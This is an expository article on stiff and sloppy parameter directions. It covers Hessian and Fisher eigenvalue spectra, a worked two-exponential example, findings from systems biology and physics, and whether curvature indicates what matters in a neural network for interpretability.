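# Stiff and sloppy parameter directions: Hessian and Fisher eigenvalues as a test of what matters in a neural network

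## What stiff and sloppy directions are

Sloppy-model analysis identifies which combinations of a model's parameters its fit to data depends on. It grew out of work on biochemical models with dozens of unknown reaction rates. The data fixed a few combinations of those rates tightly, while other combinations could change by orders of magnitude with almost no effect on the fit. Physicists call the tightly fixed combinations stiff and the loose ones sloppy.

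A neural network is also a model with adjustable constants, often billions of them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, would like to know which of those constants they can ignore. They could borrow the stiff/sloppy distinction, studying the directions to which the network's performance is sensitive and ignoring the rest. Whether that works depends a good deal on how they define "sensitive".

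### Loss, gradient and Hessian

The parameters of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights on its connections. Together they form a vector θ with n entries. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match their targets over a set of data. For least squares, it is half the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is an output minus its target. The gradient ∇L is the vector of the loss's n first derivatives, and the Hessian H is the n × n matrix of its second derivatives, with ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ in row i and column j.

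For a small step d away from a point θ*, Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ* + d) = L(θ*) + ∇L·d + ½ dᵀHd + terms of third order and higher.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the quadratic term is the first one that matters. Because H is symmetric, it has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ, which we can take to have length one. Multiplying by H only stretches an eigenvector: Hvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, and the stretching factor λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If we write the step as d = c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, the cross terms vanish and the rise in loss is approximately

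½ (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²).

So a step of length ε along vᵢ alone raises the loss by ½λᵢε². The eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along vᵢ. It is also twice the amount the loss would rise over a step of length one if the approximation held that far out. A stiff direction is an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, and a sloppy direction is one whose eigenvalue is small compared with the largest but not zero.

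Since the rise in loss grows with the square of the step, the distance we can move along a direction for a fixed rise in loss is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is that direction's eigenvalue. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, therefore measure sensitivity by the square root of the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues span a factor of a million, the parameters can move a thousand times further along the sloppiest direction than along the stiffest for the same change in behaviour.

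The same paper warns that the quadratic approximation is least reliable in sloppy directions, where it predicts little change. The quadratic term is small in these directions by definition, so higher-order terms overtake it after a smaller parameter change than in stiff directions.

### The Fisher matrix, Gauss-Newton and the empirical Fisher

The Hessian describes the loss. A closely related matrix describes the predictions themselves, without asking whether they are right. Suppose the network, given an input x, outputs a probability distribution p(y | x, θ) over possible answers y. The Fisher information matrix is

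F = average over inputs x of E[ g gᵀ ], with g = ∇ log p(y | x, θ),

where the expectation E runs over answers y drawn from the network's own distribution. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows what this measures. Move the parameters by a small step d, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new predictions and the old ones (a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are) is ½dᵀFd, up to third-order terms. This has the same form as the expansion of the loss, so we can read the eigenvalues of F in the same way, as the price of a step in changed predictions. No training labels enter the formula. Some authors sum over the data instead of averaging, which rescales all the eigenvalues together and leaves their ratios alone.

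In the least-squares case the Fisher matrix has a simple form. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives of the model's outputs, with one row per output and one column per parameter. If the model's predicted distribution is its output plus Gaussian noise of variance one, then F, summed over the data, is JᵀJ. This product is the Gauss-Newton matrix, and it is also one of two pieces of the Hessian:

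H = JᵀJ + Σ rₖ∇²fₖ,

where rₖ is the k-th residual and ∇²fₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of the k-th output. For other losses the Gauss-Newton form becomes JᵀH_LJ, with H_L the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. Martens proves that this generalised version equals the Fisher matrix for a broad class of cases that includes squared error and the usual classification loss (cross-entropy, with the softmax step that turns raw scores into probabilities counted as part of the loss).

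The Fisher matrix F and the Hessian H agree if every residual is zero, because the second piece of the formula then drops out. They can also agree for a statistical reason. Averaged over answers drawn from the model, g gᵀ equals the second derivative of −log p, and H averages that same second derivative over the labels in the data. With enough data, the two averages coincide if the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of θ reproduces the true distribution of labels, and training has found that setting. A trained network may satisfy neither condition exactly, and then F approximates H. F is also convenient because its eigenvalues are never negative, whereas those of H can be.

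Martens also states that for networks built from rectified linear units (units that pass a positive input on unchanged and output zero otherwise), the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide wherever the Hessian exists. That looks too strong. The two-weight network f = w₂·max(w₁x, 0) equals w₁w₂x where w₁x is positive, so its mixed second derivative with respect to the weights is x, which is nonzero there. The claim holds for weights within a single layer, but the residual term remains for weights in different layers.

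A third matrix, the "empirical Fisher", uses the same outer products g gᵀ as the Fisher matrix but evaluates them at the training labels instead of at answers drawn from the model. It is popular because those gradients are already available during training. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that it generally fails to capture curvature. For example, in least squares the empirical Fisher is Σ rₖ²∇fₖ∇fₖᵀ, with each term weighted by its squared residual. As the fit becomes perfect, this matrix shrinks to zero, while the true Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian.

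Classification has a milder version of the same problem. If a two-class network gives an example's correct label a probability of 0.99, the example has weight 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 in the Fisher matrix but 0.01² = 0.0001 in the empirical Fisher, about a hundred times less. So the empirical Fisher underweights the examples that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

The true and empirical Fisher matrices converge at the optimum of a well-specified model with plenty of data, but good accuracy doesn't show that these conditions hold. In one of Kunstner and colleagues' demonstrations, simple classifiers with at least 85% accuracy were misspecified, and the empirical Fisher was a poor approximation of the true Fisher even at the minimum. The well-specified classifier in the same demonstration reached only 73%. They also point out that drawing one label per input from the model gives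 an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation as the empirical Fisher. Several studies of curvature in neural networks have nevertheless used the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian, so it is worth checking which matrix a reported spectrum belongs to.

### Two decaying exponentials

The standard toy example in this literature is a sum of exponential decays, such as the signal from a mixture of radioactive substances. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, use the version with two decay rates measured at three times:

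y(t) = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t).

Suppose θ = (1, 1.2) fits the data at t = 1, 2, 3 perfectly, so that the Hessian is exactly JᵀJ. The derivative of y with respect to θ₁ is −t·exp(−θ₁t), and likewise for θ₂.

| t | y(t) | ∂y/∂θ₁ | ∂y/∂θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.669 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | 0.226 | −0.271 | −0.181 |
| 3 | 0.077 | −0.149 | −0.082 |

The last two columns are the Jacobian. They are nearly proportional, so raising either rate changes the outputs in almost the same pattern. The top-left entry of JᵀJ is the sum of squares of the θ₁ column, 0.13534 + 0.07326 + 0.02231 = 0.23091. The bottom-right entry is the same sum for the θ₂ column, 0.13036, and the off-diagonal entry is the sum of products of the two columns, 0.17216.

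For a 2 × 2 matrix the eigenvalues solve λ² − (trace)λ + (determinant) = 0. The trace is 0.23091 + 0.13036 = 0.36127. The determinant is 0.23091 × 0.13036 − 0.17216² = 0.00046. The solutions are λ₁ ≈ 0.360 and λ₂ ≈ 0.0013, a ratio of about 280. Substituting λ₁ into the first row of (JᵀJ − λI)v = 0 gives v₂/v₁ = (0.35998 − 0.23091)/0.17216 ≈ 0.75, so the stiff eigenvector, scaled to length one, is (0.80, 0.60). The sloppy direction is perpendicular to it, along (0.60, −0.80).

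The data tightly constrain a weighted sum of the two rates, which is roughly how fast the whole signal decays. They barely constrain a second combination, which is close to the difference between the rates. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) attributes this to compensation, since we can lower one rate if we raise the other to make up for it.

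The quadratic approximation is fairly accurate along the stiff direction. For a step of 0.1, it predicts a rise in loss of 0.0018, and the actual rise is 0.0016 going one way and 0.0020 going the other. It is less accurate along the sloppy direction, where it predicts a rise of 0.0000064 for the same step, and the actual rises are 0.0000071 and 0.0000154. The larger rise is more than double the prediction after a step of only 0.1, which is a small example of what Gutenkunst and colleagues warned about. Both rises are still tiny, so the direction is sloppy despite the error.

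Imperfect fits cause a similar asymmetry. Suppose the residual vector has length 0.1 and θ = (1, 1.2) is still the minimum. The second piece of the Hessian then changes the stiff eigenvalue by about 0.2% and the sloppy one by about 10%. The Gauss-Newton approximation is therefore more accurate for stiff directions than for sloppy ones.

Knowing the entire decay curve instead of three measurements barely helps, because two exponentials with similar rates look alike. *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, by Waterfall, Casey and colleagues, gives a formula for the Hessian when the entire curve is known, weighted evenly in the logarithm of time, with the logarithms of the rates as parameters. For rates of 1 and 1.2, the formula gives an eigenvalue ratio of 241.

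Switching to logarithms changes the eigenvalues, because they depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. Transtrum and colleagues note that changing the units of one rate from hertz to kilohertz multiplies a row and a column of the Fisher matrix by a thousand, which changes the eigenvalues but none of the predictions. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016) conclude in *The geometry of sloppiness* that sloppiness compares the distance between predictions with the distance between parameters, measured in a chosen metric. For neural networks, that metric is usually the Euclidean distance between weight vectors. This choice is a convention, so a reported curvature is incomplete unless its coordinates are stated.

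### Sloppy spectra

Two eigenvalues can show a stiff and a sloppy direction, but a pattern appears only with more parameters. A spectrum (the full list of eigenvalues) is sloppy when the eigenvalues spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many factors of ten, with no clear gap. From stiffest to sloppiest, each direction then matters less than the one before it by a roughly constant factor. Waterfall and colleagues computed the spectrum for a mixture of twelve common radioactive substances and found that successive eigenvalues differed by nearly a factor of ten, with the largest 10¹⁰ times the smallest.

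No fixed threshold determines how widely the eigenvalues must spread for a model to count as sloppy. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, infer from earlier work that about three orders of magnitude between the largest and smallest eigenvalues suffice. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) reports six orders of magnitude as the mark of a sloppy model and about two as typical of a non-sloppy one, and also uses three as its dividing line. The two-exponential example spans about two and a half orders of magnitude, so it would not qualify as sloppy.

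Many models are not sloppy. Fitting a plane to a cloud of points by linear regression gives eigenvalues of roughly similar size. For polynomials, sloppiness depends on the choice of parameters. If we fit a polynomial on the interval from 0 to 1 and use the coefficients of 1, x, x² and higher powers as parameters, the spectrum is extremely sloppy, because the higher powers all have much the same shape. If we write the same polynomial as a sum of suitably scaled Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal, the Hessian is a constant multiple of the identity matrix and the sloppiness disappears. Waterfall and colleagues call the original coefficients a perverse set of coordinates. They add that nonlinear models are harder to fix, because the better coordinates change from place to place and we may not know how to find them.

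Because a sloppy spectrum has no gap between large and small eigenvalues, it has no natural cutoff for dropping unimportant directions. We have to choose one based on how much error we will tolerate.

### Sloppy, flat and free

Writers often group together everything at the bottom of the spectrum. Quinn and colleagues, for example, count zero eigenvalues as sloppy. It is better to separate three cases when asking what matters in a network.

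A sloppy direction has a small but positive eigenvalue, like (0.60, −0.80) in the example above. The loss does rise along it, just slowly.

A flat direction has zero curvature, though the loss may still change at higher order. The two-exponential model has a flat direction when the true rates are equal. At θ = (1, 1), the two columns of the Jacobian are identical, so the eigenvalue along (1, −1) is exactly zero. But moving the rates apart to 1 + δ and 1 − δ still changes the curve, and the loss grows as about 0.31δ⁴. A point where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues is called degenerate, and a second-order approximation doesn't fully describe the loss around it.

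A free direction is one along which the parameters can move a finite distance without changing the outputs on the data. Dufresne and colleagues give the example of someone who picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it four times. If the coins have the same bias, the probability of picking the first coin can take any value without changing the probability of any result. In a network, we can double the weight going into a rectified linear unit that has no bias term and halve the weight coming out, and every output stays the same. The path may curve, as it does here, because the product of the two weights has to stay fixed.

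Every free direction has zero curvature, but a direction can be sloppy, or even have zero curvature, without being free. Dufresne and colleagues show that in the two-exponential model the only other parameter setting with the same outputs as (θ₁, θ₂) is the swapped pair (θ₂, θ₁), and no continuous path of equivalent settings connects the two. Perfect measurements would therefore determine both rates, but not which is which. Chis and colleagues make the same point about larger models in the title of their paper.

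### Mechanistic importance and the relevance criterion

Curvature describes how small parameter changes affect the average loss, but this does not yet explain how a network works. Interpretability researchers usually judge a component's importance by ablation, which means removing the component and seeing what changes. For example, they might set its activation to zero or replace that activation with its average over the data. The mechanistic importance of a component is how much the network's computation changes, on at least some inputs, when we remove or alter it.

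The toy model shows how different the two questions are. Ablating the second exponential means deleting the term exp(−1.2t), which is the same as sending θ₂ to infinity. The output at t = 1 falls from 0.669 to 0.368, and the loss rises from zero to about 0.05, some 3,000 times the largest rise we saw for a step of 0.1 along the sloppy direction. Both exponentials clearly contribute to the output. This is consistent with the sloppy eigenvalue, which shows only that small changes to the two rates can offset each other. That is a property of a combination of parameters, not of either exponential.

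The definition of mechanistic importance also includes the phrase "on at least some inputs", which has no counterpart in the Hessian. The Hessian averages over the data, so a component that is decisive for one input in a million contributes about a millionth of the curvature it would if every input relied on it.

Curvature is still plausibly linked to what matters in a network's computation. If changing part of the network changes what it does, we would expect the loss or the predictions to change too. If small changes in some direction have no noticeable effect, we might suspect that the direction matters little. The relevance criterion generalizes this into a rule that a direction in parameter space matters to the network's computation in proportion to its curvature. If the rule holds, we can compute the spectrum, keep the stiff directions and ignore the rest when we try to explain the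 network. But it holds only under certain premises, which the definitions alone do not establish.

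## What sloppy-model analysis found in systems biology

A cell responds to a growth factor through a chain of chemical reactions, which systems biologists model with differential equations. Each reaction has constants, such as a rate or a binding strength, and biologists have measured few of these inside living cells. In the 2003 paper *Statistical mechanical approaches to models with many poorly known parameters*, Kevin Brown and James Sethna proposed a method for such models. They drew many sets of constants consistent with the data, rather than using only the best-fitting set, and looked at how much the predictions varied across them.

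Brown and other colleagues then applied this approach to growth-factor signalling in PC12 cells, a line of rat tumour cells. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues recount in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007) that the group fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Each parameter's 95% confidence interval spanned more than a factor of 50. The model's predictions of how the cells would behave under interventions were still tight enough to be useful, and experiments confirmed some of them. The model's eigenvalues were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, a pattern the group named sloppy.

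### Seventeen published models

A model with 48 parameters and 68 data points might be sloppy only because the data are scarce. Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore surveyed 17 models from the literature, including Brown's, covering cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. The smallest had about ten parameters and the largest more than two hundred. They compared each model's simulations with its own output at the published parameters instead of with experiments, measuring how far the concentrations of all the chemicals moved over the whole time course as the parameters changed. They took derivatives with respect to the logarithms of the parameters, so that the curvature reflected proportional changes and did not depend on units.

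All 17 spectra were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The spread did not come only from mixing fast reactions with slow ones, because the eigenvalues still spanned about five orders of magnitude when the group rescaled Brown's model so that every rate constant and concentration equalled one.

The group also checked whether the eigenvectors line up with individual parameters. For each parameter, they compared how far it can move while the others stay fixed with how far it can move when the others adjust to compensate. These distances are equal when an eigenvector lies along that parameter, but the group rarely found them equal. So a sloppy direction usually combines several parameters, and a modeller can't eliminate it by removing just one.

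Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, use sloppiness to explain why a model of fruit-fly development works at a surprisingly large share of random parameter settings. Another group had built the model, which has 48 parameters and describes the genes that lay down the embryo's stripes, and found that about one random setting in 200 gave the right pattern. If all 48 parameters mattered equally and independently, a random value of each would have to be acceptable about 90% of the time. (Daniels and colleagues give 94%, but that would make about one setting in 20 work.) The result is much less surprising if only about five combinations of parameters matter, each with a 35% chance of being acceptable, since 0.35⁵ is roughly one in 200. They argue that evolution need not have selected for this robustness, because networks of chemical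 reactions tend to have it anyway.

### Tight predictions from loose parameters

Predictions can be precise when the parameters are not because a fit leaves errors of a particular shape. It lets the parameters wander far along sloppy directions, where the model's behaviour hardly changes, and holds them close along stiff ones. In the quadratic approximation, with each residual measured in units of its experimental error, the variance of a prediction y is

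(∇y·v₁)²/λ₁ + (∇y·v₂)²/λ₂ + … + (∇y·vₙ)²/λₙ.

A sloppy direction puts a small λ in the denominator, which makes the prediction very uncertain unless the numerator is also small. The numerator is small when the prediction barely changes along that direction. In the two-exponential example, measurement errors of 0.01 leave the rates uncertain by about 0.17 and 0.22, but the signal at the unmeasured time t = 1.5 uncertain by only 0.007.

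Measuring the parameters one at a time works much less well than fitting them collectively, because the errors then don't tend to lie along sloppy directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues used the growth-factor model to predict the activity of a protein called ERK after one branch of the network is blocked. This prediction depends on 24 of the model's 48 parameters. To match the precision of the collective fit, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within 25%. If they measured 23 that well and knew the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would be close to useless, even though they would know every parameter more precisely than they would from the collective fit. About 18 of the 24 parameters can spoil the prediction in this way.

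The variance formula is only a rough guide because it relies on the quadratic approximation. For one prediction of the growth-factor model, Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the formula greatly overstated the uncertainty they got by sampling acceptable parameter sets. Precision also depends on what is being predicted. According to Transtrum and colleagues, a prediction is well constrained if it depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. The outcome of a new experiment may well depend on other combinations.

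### Why so many models are sloppy

The usual explanation is that parameters compensate for one another, and Waterfall and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They assume that the model fits perfectly, so that H = JᵀJ. They also assume that its n parameters are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves every output unchanged, as with the decay rates in a radioactive mixture. Finally, they assume that all the parameters lie within a small distance ε of a common value. The j-th parameter's offset from that value is εⱼ.

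Because the parameters are interchangeable, the outputs depend on them only through the sums μₖ = ε₁ᵏ + … + εₙᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first sum gives the parameters' average, the second adds information about their spread, and the third about their skew. By the chain rule, the Jacobian is a product, J = AV. Column k of A holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to μₖ, multiplied by k. V is a Vandermonde matrix, which means its rows are successive powers of the same numbers, and its entry in row k and column j is εⱼᵏ⁻¹.

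The first row of V is all ones, the entries in the second row are at most ε, those in the third are at most ε², and so on, so each row adds less to the outputs than the previous row. The m-th largest eigenvalue of H is at most a constant times ε²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾. With ε = 0.1, we expect each eigenvalue to be about a hundred times smaller than the one before it.

Waterfall and colleagues rest this final step on a conjecture about matrices, which they tested numerically but did not prove. The bound does follow from a standard inequality, though. If we write V as the diagonal matrix of powers 1, ε, ε², … times a matrix with entries no larger than one, the m-th singular value of J is at most ε to the power m − 1 times the largest singular values of the other two factors. (The eigenvalues of H are the squares of the singular values of J.)

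The weak point of this explanation is its assumption that parameters are interchangeable, which Waterfall and colleagues themselves call strong. A reaction rate, for example, cannot be swapped with a binding strength. They conjecture that real models contain several groups of nearly interchangeable parameters, each with its own evenly spaced spectrum. To illustrate this, they treated the initial amount of each element in the radioactive mixture as a further unknown. The spectrum was evenly spaced when only the decay rates or only the amounts varied, but not when both varied together.

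A second explanation is geometric and doesn't require interchangeable parameters. In a space with one axis for each measurement, each setting of the parameters corresponds to the point given by the values it predicts. Together, these points form a surface called the model manifold, which generally has as many dimensions as the model has parameters. Transtrum and colleagues measure its width in different directions along geodesics, the nearest thing to straight lines on a curved surface. In sloppy models, the widths shrink exponentially from one direction to the next. The group calls this shape a hyper-ribbon because it is a many-dimensional version of an ordinary ribbon, which is long, fairly narrow and very thin.

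Theorems about interpolation explain the shape when the predictions are smooth curves in time. Fixing a curve's value at one time limits its values at nearby times, and the range of possible values shrinks exponentially as we fix more points. The proof covers models with a single smooth variable such as time, so it doesn't automatically extend to a network whose inputs are images or sentences.

The widths of the manifold are distances between predictions, so unlike the eigenvalues, they do not depend on the choice of coordinates. With logarithmic parameters, the square roots of the Fisher eigenvalues approximate these widths well.

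### Diffusion and magnets

Physicists had a precise notion of relevance before anyone studied sloppy models. Renormalization, a method for working out how a system looks at larger and larger scales, separates relevant combinations of microscopic parameters, which still affect large-scale behaviour, from irrelevant ones, whose effects fade as the scale grows. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) asked in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* whether the Fisher matrix would identify the same combinations.

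Their first model has particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters give the probabilities of staying put or of jumping up to three sites left or right. If we observe the particles after one step, the Fisher matrix is the identity, because the density at each site directly measures one parameter. After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The three stiffest directions change the total number of particles, their average drift, and the rate at which they spread out. These are the constants of the diffusion equation. The remaining directions affect finer details of the distribution's shape, which become harder to measure with every step.

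The second model is the Ising model of a magnet, a grid of spins that each point up or down and influence their neighbours. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters, one for an external magnetic field and the rest for couplings between nearby spins, and simulated a 64 × 64 grid at the critical temperature, where the magnet is on the verge of ordering. They computed the Fisher matrix for an observer who sees only every second spin, then every fourth, and so on. As the observer saw fewer spins, two eigenvalues barely shrank while the others fell steadily. The eigenvectors of those two correspond to the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, which are the two relevant quantities in renormalization theory.

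This is probably the best evidence that stiffness can track relevance, since an independent theory tells us which parameters matter. But stiffness here identifies what matters for the chosen observations, and different observations would give a different list of parameters. Neither model is sloppy for an observer who sees every spin or every single step, and the sloppy spectrum appears only when the observations are coarse. For example, someone who sees only the late-time cloud of particles cannot recover the individual hopping probabilities, even though the particles still move by hopping.

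### Following a model to its boundary

In 2014, Transtrum and Qiu introduced the manifold boundary approximation method for simplifying models. They rejected deleting the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which is the obvious approach if sloppy directions hardly matter.

One problem is that eigenvectors mix parameters with separate meanings. Fixing a weighted sum of forty reaction rates and binding strengths removes a degree of freedom, but it doesn't remove a reaction or simplify an equation. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already warned that the eigenvectors may be of little use for reducing models. Eigenvectors with similar sloppy eigenvalues blend almost arbitrarily, and stiff eigenvectors can include unimportant parameters. The other problem is that eigenvectors rotate as the parameters change, so a direction that is sloppy at one point may not stay sloppy further along.

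Transtrum and Qiu's alternative uses the fact that a model manifold often has edges. Many parameters can go to zero or infinity while the predictions stay finite, and at those extremes the model turns into a simpler one. Transtrum (2016), in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models*, sets out the procedure after a preliminary choice of which behaviours the simpler model has to reproduce:

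1. Compute the Fisher matrix at the fitted parameters and find the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Set off in that direction and follow a geodesic. For least squares, the path obeys θ̈ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀf̈, where θ̈ is the acceleration of the parameters and f̈ is the second derivative of the outputs along the current direction of travel. The correction keeps the predictions moving as straight as the manifold allows. Continue until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and falls far below the rest. By then its eigenvector usually involves only a few parameters, which are heading for zero or infinity together.
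3. Work out that limit in the equations by hand. The result is a model with one parameter fewer.
4. Refit the new model to the old one's predictions, and start again.

Transtrum's worked example is a small model of biological adaptation, in which a substance A promotes the growth of an inhibitor B:

dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂AB and dB/dt = k₁A(1 − B).

Along the geodesic, k₁ goes to zero and k₂ to infinity while their product stays finite. B then becomes vanishingly small, but its effect on A does not, because k₂ multiplies it. If we define B̃ = k₂B and k̃ = k₁k₂, the limit is

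dA/dt = (1 − A) − AB̃ and dB̃/dt = k̃A.

The reduced model has one fewer parameter, and the feedback from A through the inhibitor and back to A remains visible in its equations. Following the geodesic in the opposite direction sends k₁ to infinity instead. B then equals one at all times, leaving only dA/dt = (1 − A) − k₂A, which has no feedback. Transtrum accepts that reduced models are not unique, but reports that in larger models the order of the steps makes little difference to the final result. Still, two edges of the same manifold can give different mechanisms, which matters to anyone trying to infer a mechanism from a reduced model.

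The method's main success is the growth-factor model. Transtrum and colleagues show that the model's sloppiest eigenvector mixes many parameters at the start, but by the edge of the model manifold it involves only two, a reaction rate and a saturation constant that go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed. Repeating the procedure cuts the model from 48 parameters and 29 equations to 12 parameters and 6 equations. The smaller model fits the same data, makes the same predictions and is no longer sloppy. One of its parameters is an explicit combination of seven of the original constants, so a biologist can still see how a drug or mutation would change it.

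Transtrum includes artificial neural networks among the kinds of model that have suitable edges. Applying the method to a large network would be difficult, because it recomputes the Fisher matrix all along each path, removes parameters one at a time, and requires someone to work out each limit.

### Can experiments measure sloppy parameters?

Chis and colleagues argue that some modellers confused sloppiness with a lack of identifiability when they took the survey to mean that biochemical constants can't be measured. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine it, at least among nearby values. Chis and colleagues tested six sloppy models, including Brown's with its 48 parameters, and found that all six were at least locally identifiable in this sense. With perfect data, then, none of these models has a direction in which its parameters can vary freely,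 however small its eigenvalues.

Noisy data are harder to deal with, but the experimenter has some control over the data. Chis and colleagues use the model to choose new experiments, for example by looking for conditions that maximize the smallest Fisher eigenvalue. A direction that is sloppy in one set of experiments may be much stiffer in another. Gutenkunst and colleagues agree that sloppiness depends on the data as well as the model, and that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce sloppiness.

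Transtrum and colleagues reply that such measurements are possible but mostly not worth the effort. They compare this to working out every mechanical and electrical property of a water molecule to predict a diffusion constant that one could simply measure. They add that real models always leave reactions out. The loosely determined constants can compensate for the missing reactions, so a model with every constant fixed at its true microscopic value might no longer fit the data.

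This argument justifies using sloppy models for prediction, but it does not show that sloppy parameters are meaningless. Chis and colleagues are right to reject that stronger claim, because a reaction rate is a fact about the cell whether or not it affects the results of a particular experiment.

### Stiff directions that can be removed

The doubtful cases so far have been at the sloppy end of the spectrum. Guidetti, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) find others at the stiff end in *From Overparameterised Expressions to Parsimonious Models*. They study symbolic regression, in which a program evolves formulas to fit data. The formulas tend to include terms that do nothing or only fit noise, which the group wants to remove.

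Suppose the data come from a straight line and the program returns a line plus an extra term bx². If x takes large values, a small change in b changes the predictions a lot, so b has high curvature and the data constrain it tightly. But the best-fitting b is close to zero, so deleting the term barely worsens the fit.

Guidetti and colleagues therefore use two measurements. One is the eigenvalue. The other is the distance from the fitted parameters to a simpler formula. For deleting a parameter θₖ, the squared distance is

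d² = θₖ²/(F⁻¹)ₖₖ,

where F is the Fisher matrix summed over the data and (F⁻¹)ₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of its inverse. This is the squared ratio of the parameter to its standard error. It is also twice the rise in loss that the quadratic approximation predicts if we set θₖ to zero and let the other parameters readjust. Values below 16 make a deletion worth trying. Combining the two measurements gives five types of direction:

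| Type | Eigenvalue | Close to a simpler formula? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unidentifiable | Zero | Distance undefined | Fix a redundant parameter |
| Spurious stiff | Large | Yes, parameter near zero | Delete the term |
| Legitimate stiff | Large | No | Keep |
| Spurious sloppy | Small | Yes, parameter near zero, near infinity or equal to another | Delete, take the limit or merge |
| Legitimate sloppy | Small | No | Keep, or drop for a rougher model |

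The bx² term is spurious stiff. Guidetti and colleagues regard such terms as among the safest to remove, and point out that a method that looks only for small eigenvalues will never select them for removal. Legitimate sloppy directions make a small but stable contribution that an eigenvalue cutoff would discard. Both are counterexamples to the relevance criterion if we take it to mean that curvature alone determines which parts of a fitted model matter.

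The group's method accepts a deletion only if the refitted formula still predicts held-out data about as well. The group tested it on ten problems at two noise levels. In the 14 cases where the correct formula was recoverable, the method found it in 47% of runs on average. The group also tested a version that considers only the parameter most involved in the sloppiest direction at each step. The full method's median advantage over this version was 40 percentage points. The full method also gave the better combination of size and accuracy more often in all six sets of formulas taken from actual symbolic-regression runs.

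These comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from removing spurious stiff terms, because the sloppiest-only version also has far fewer candidates to choose from at each step. Guidetti and colleagues also say that this version does not faithfully reproduce the manifold boundary method. The algebraic example doesn't depend on such a comparison, since its extra term has high curvature and can be removed whichever pruning method we use.

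## The argument that sensitive directions are the relevant ones

To see why the relevance criterion fails for terms like bx² in symbolic regression, it helps to write out the argument behind it. Getting from "the loss is sensitive to this direction" to "this direction matters to the network's computation" takes at least six premises:

1. The loss registers every change of function. If a step in parameter space changes what the network does, the loss changes too.
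2. The parameter coordinates give a meaningful unit of distance. A step of length 0.1 is an equally large change whichever way it points.
3. Sensitivity to a small step predicts the cost of removal. If nudging a component raises the loss a lot, so does deleting it, and if nudging it does little, so does deleting it.
4. An average over data represents every input. No important mechanism is so rarely used that it vanishes from the average.
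5. Second order is enough. The quadratic approximation captures how the loss changes, even where the curvature is zero.
6. Eigenvectors are the units of the computation. Each one corresponds to something the network does, and not to a blend of unrelated things.

We examine premises 1 to 3 here and leave 4 to 6 for later sections. Premise 1 is fairly easy to fix. Premise 2 requires an assumption about distance that we cannot get from the curvature. Premise 3 is false as stated, but pruning researchers found a better formula decades ago.

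### Premise 1: the loss registers every change of function

The training loss is an average score against the correct answers, so two networks that make different mistakes can have the same loss. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out that unless a network has reached the best possible loss, the region of equal loss around it can contain networks that compute different functions.

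The loss can have zero curvature in a parameter that strongly affects the model's outputs. Suppose a model with one parameter φ and two training inputs outputs cos φ on the first input and sin φ on the second, and both targets are zero. The loss is ½(cos²φ + sin²φ), which equals ½ for every φ, so the curvature is zero and φ is irrelevant by the relevance criterion. Yet moving φ from 0 to π/2 changes the outputs from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The curvature is zero because the two pieces of the Hessian cancel exactly, with JᵀJ equal to 1 and the residual piece equal to −1.

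Bushnaq and colleagues propose to replace the training loss with what they call the behavioural loss. It compares the altered network with the original network instead of with the labels:

L_B(θ | θ*) = (1/n) Σ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where θ* is the original parameter vector, f_θ(x) is the output on input x with parameters θ, and the sum runs over the n inputs in the training data. In the example, this comes to 1 − cos(φ − φ*), which has a curvature of 1 at φ*. The parameter now counts.

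The new loss fixes two problems with the ordinary loss. Two networks can have the same ordinary loss while computing different functions, but the new loss is zero only if they give the same output on every input in the data. The ordinary loss can also have a nonzero gradient at θ* if training stopped early. The new loss always has a minimum there, so its gradient is zero and its expansion around θ* starts with the quadratic term. For a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may work better than squared distance.

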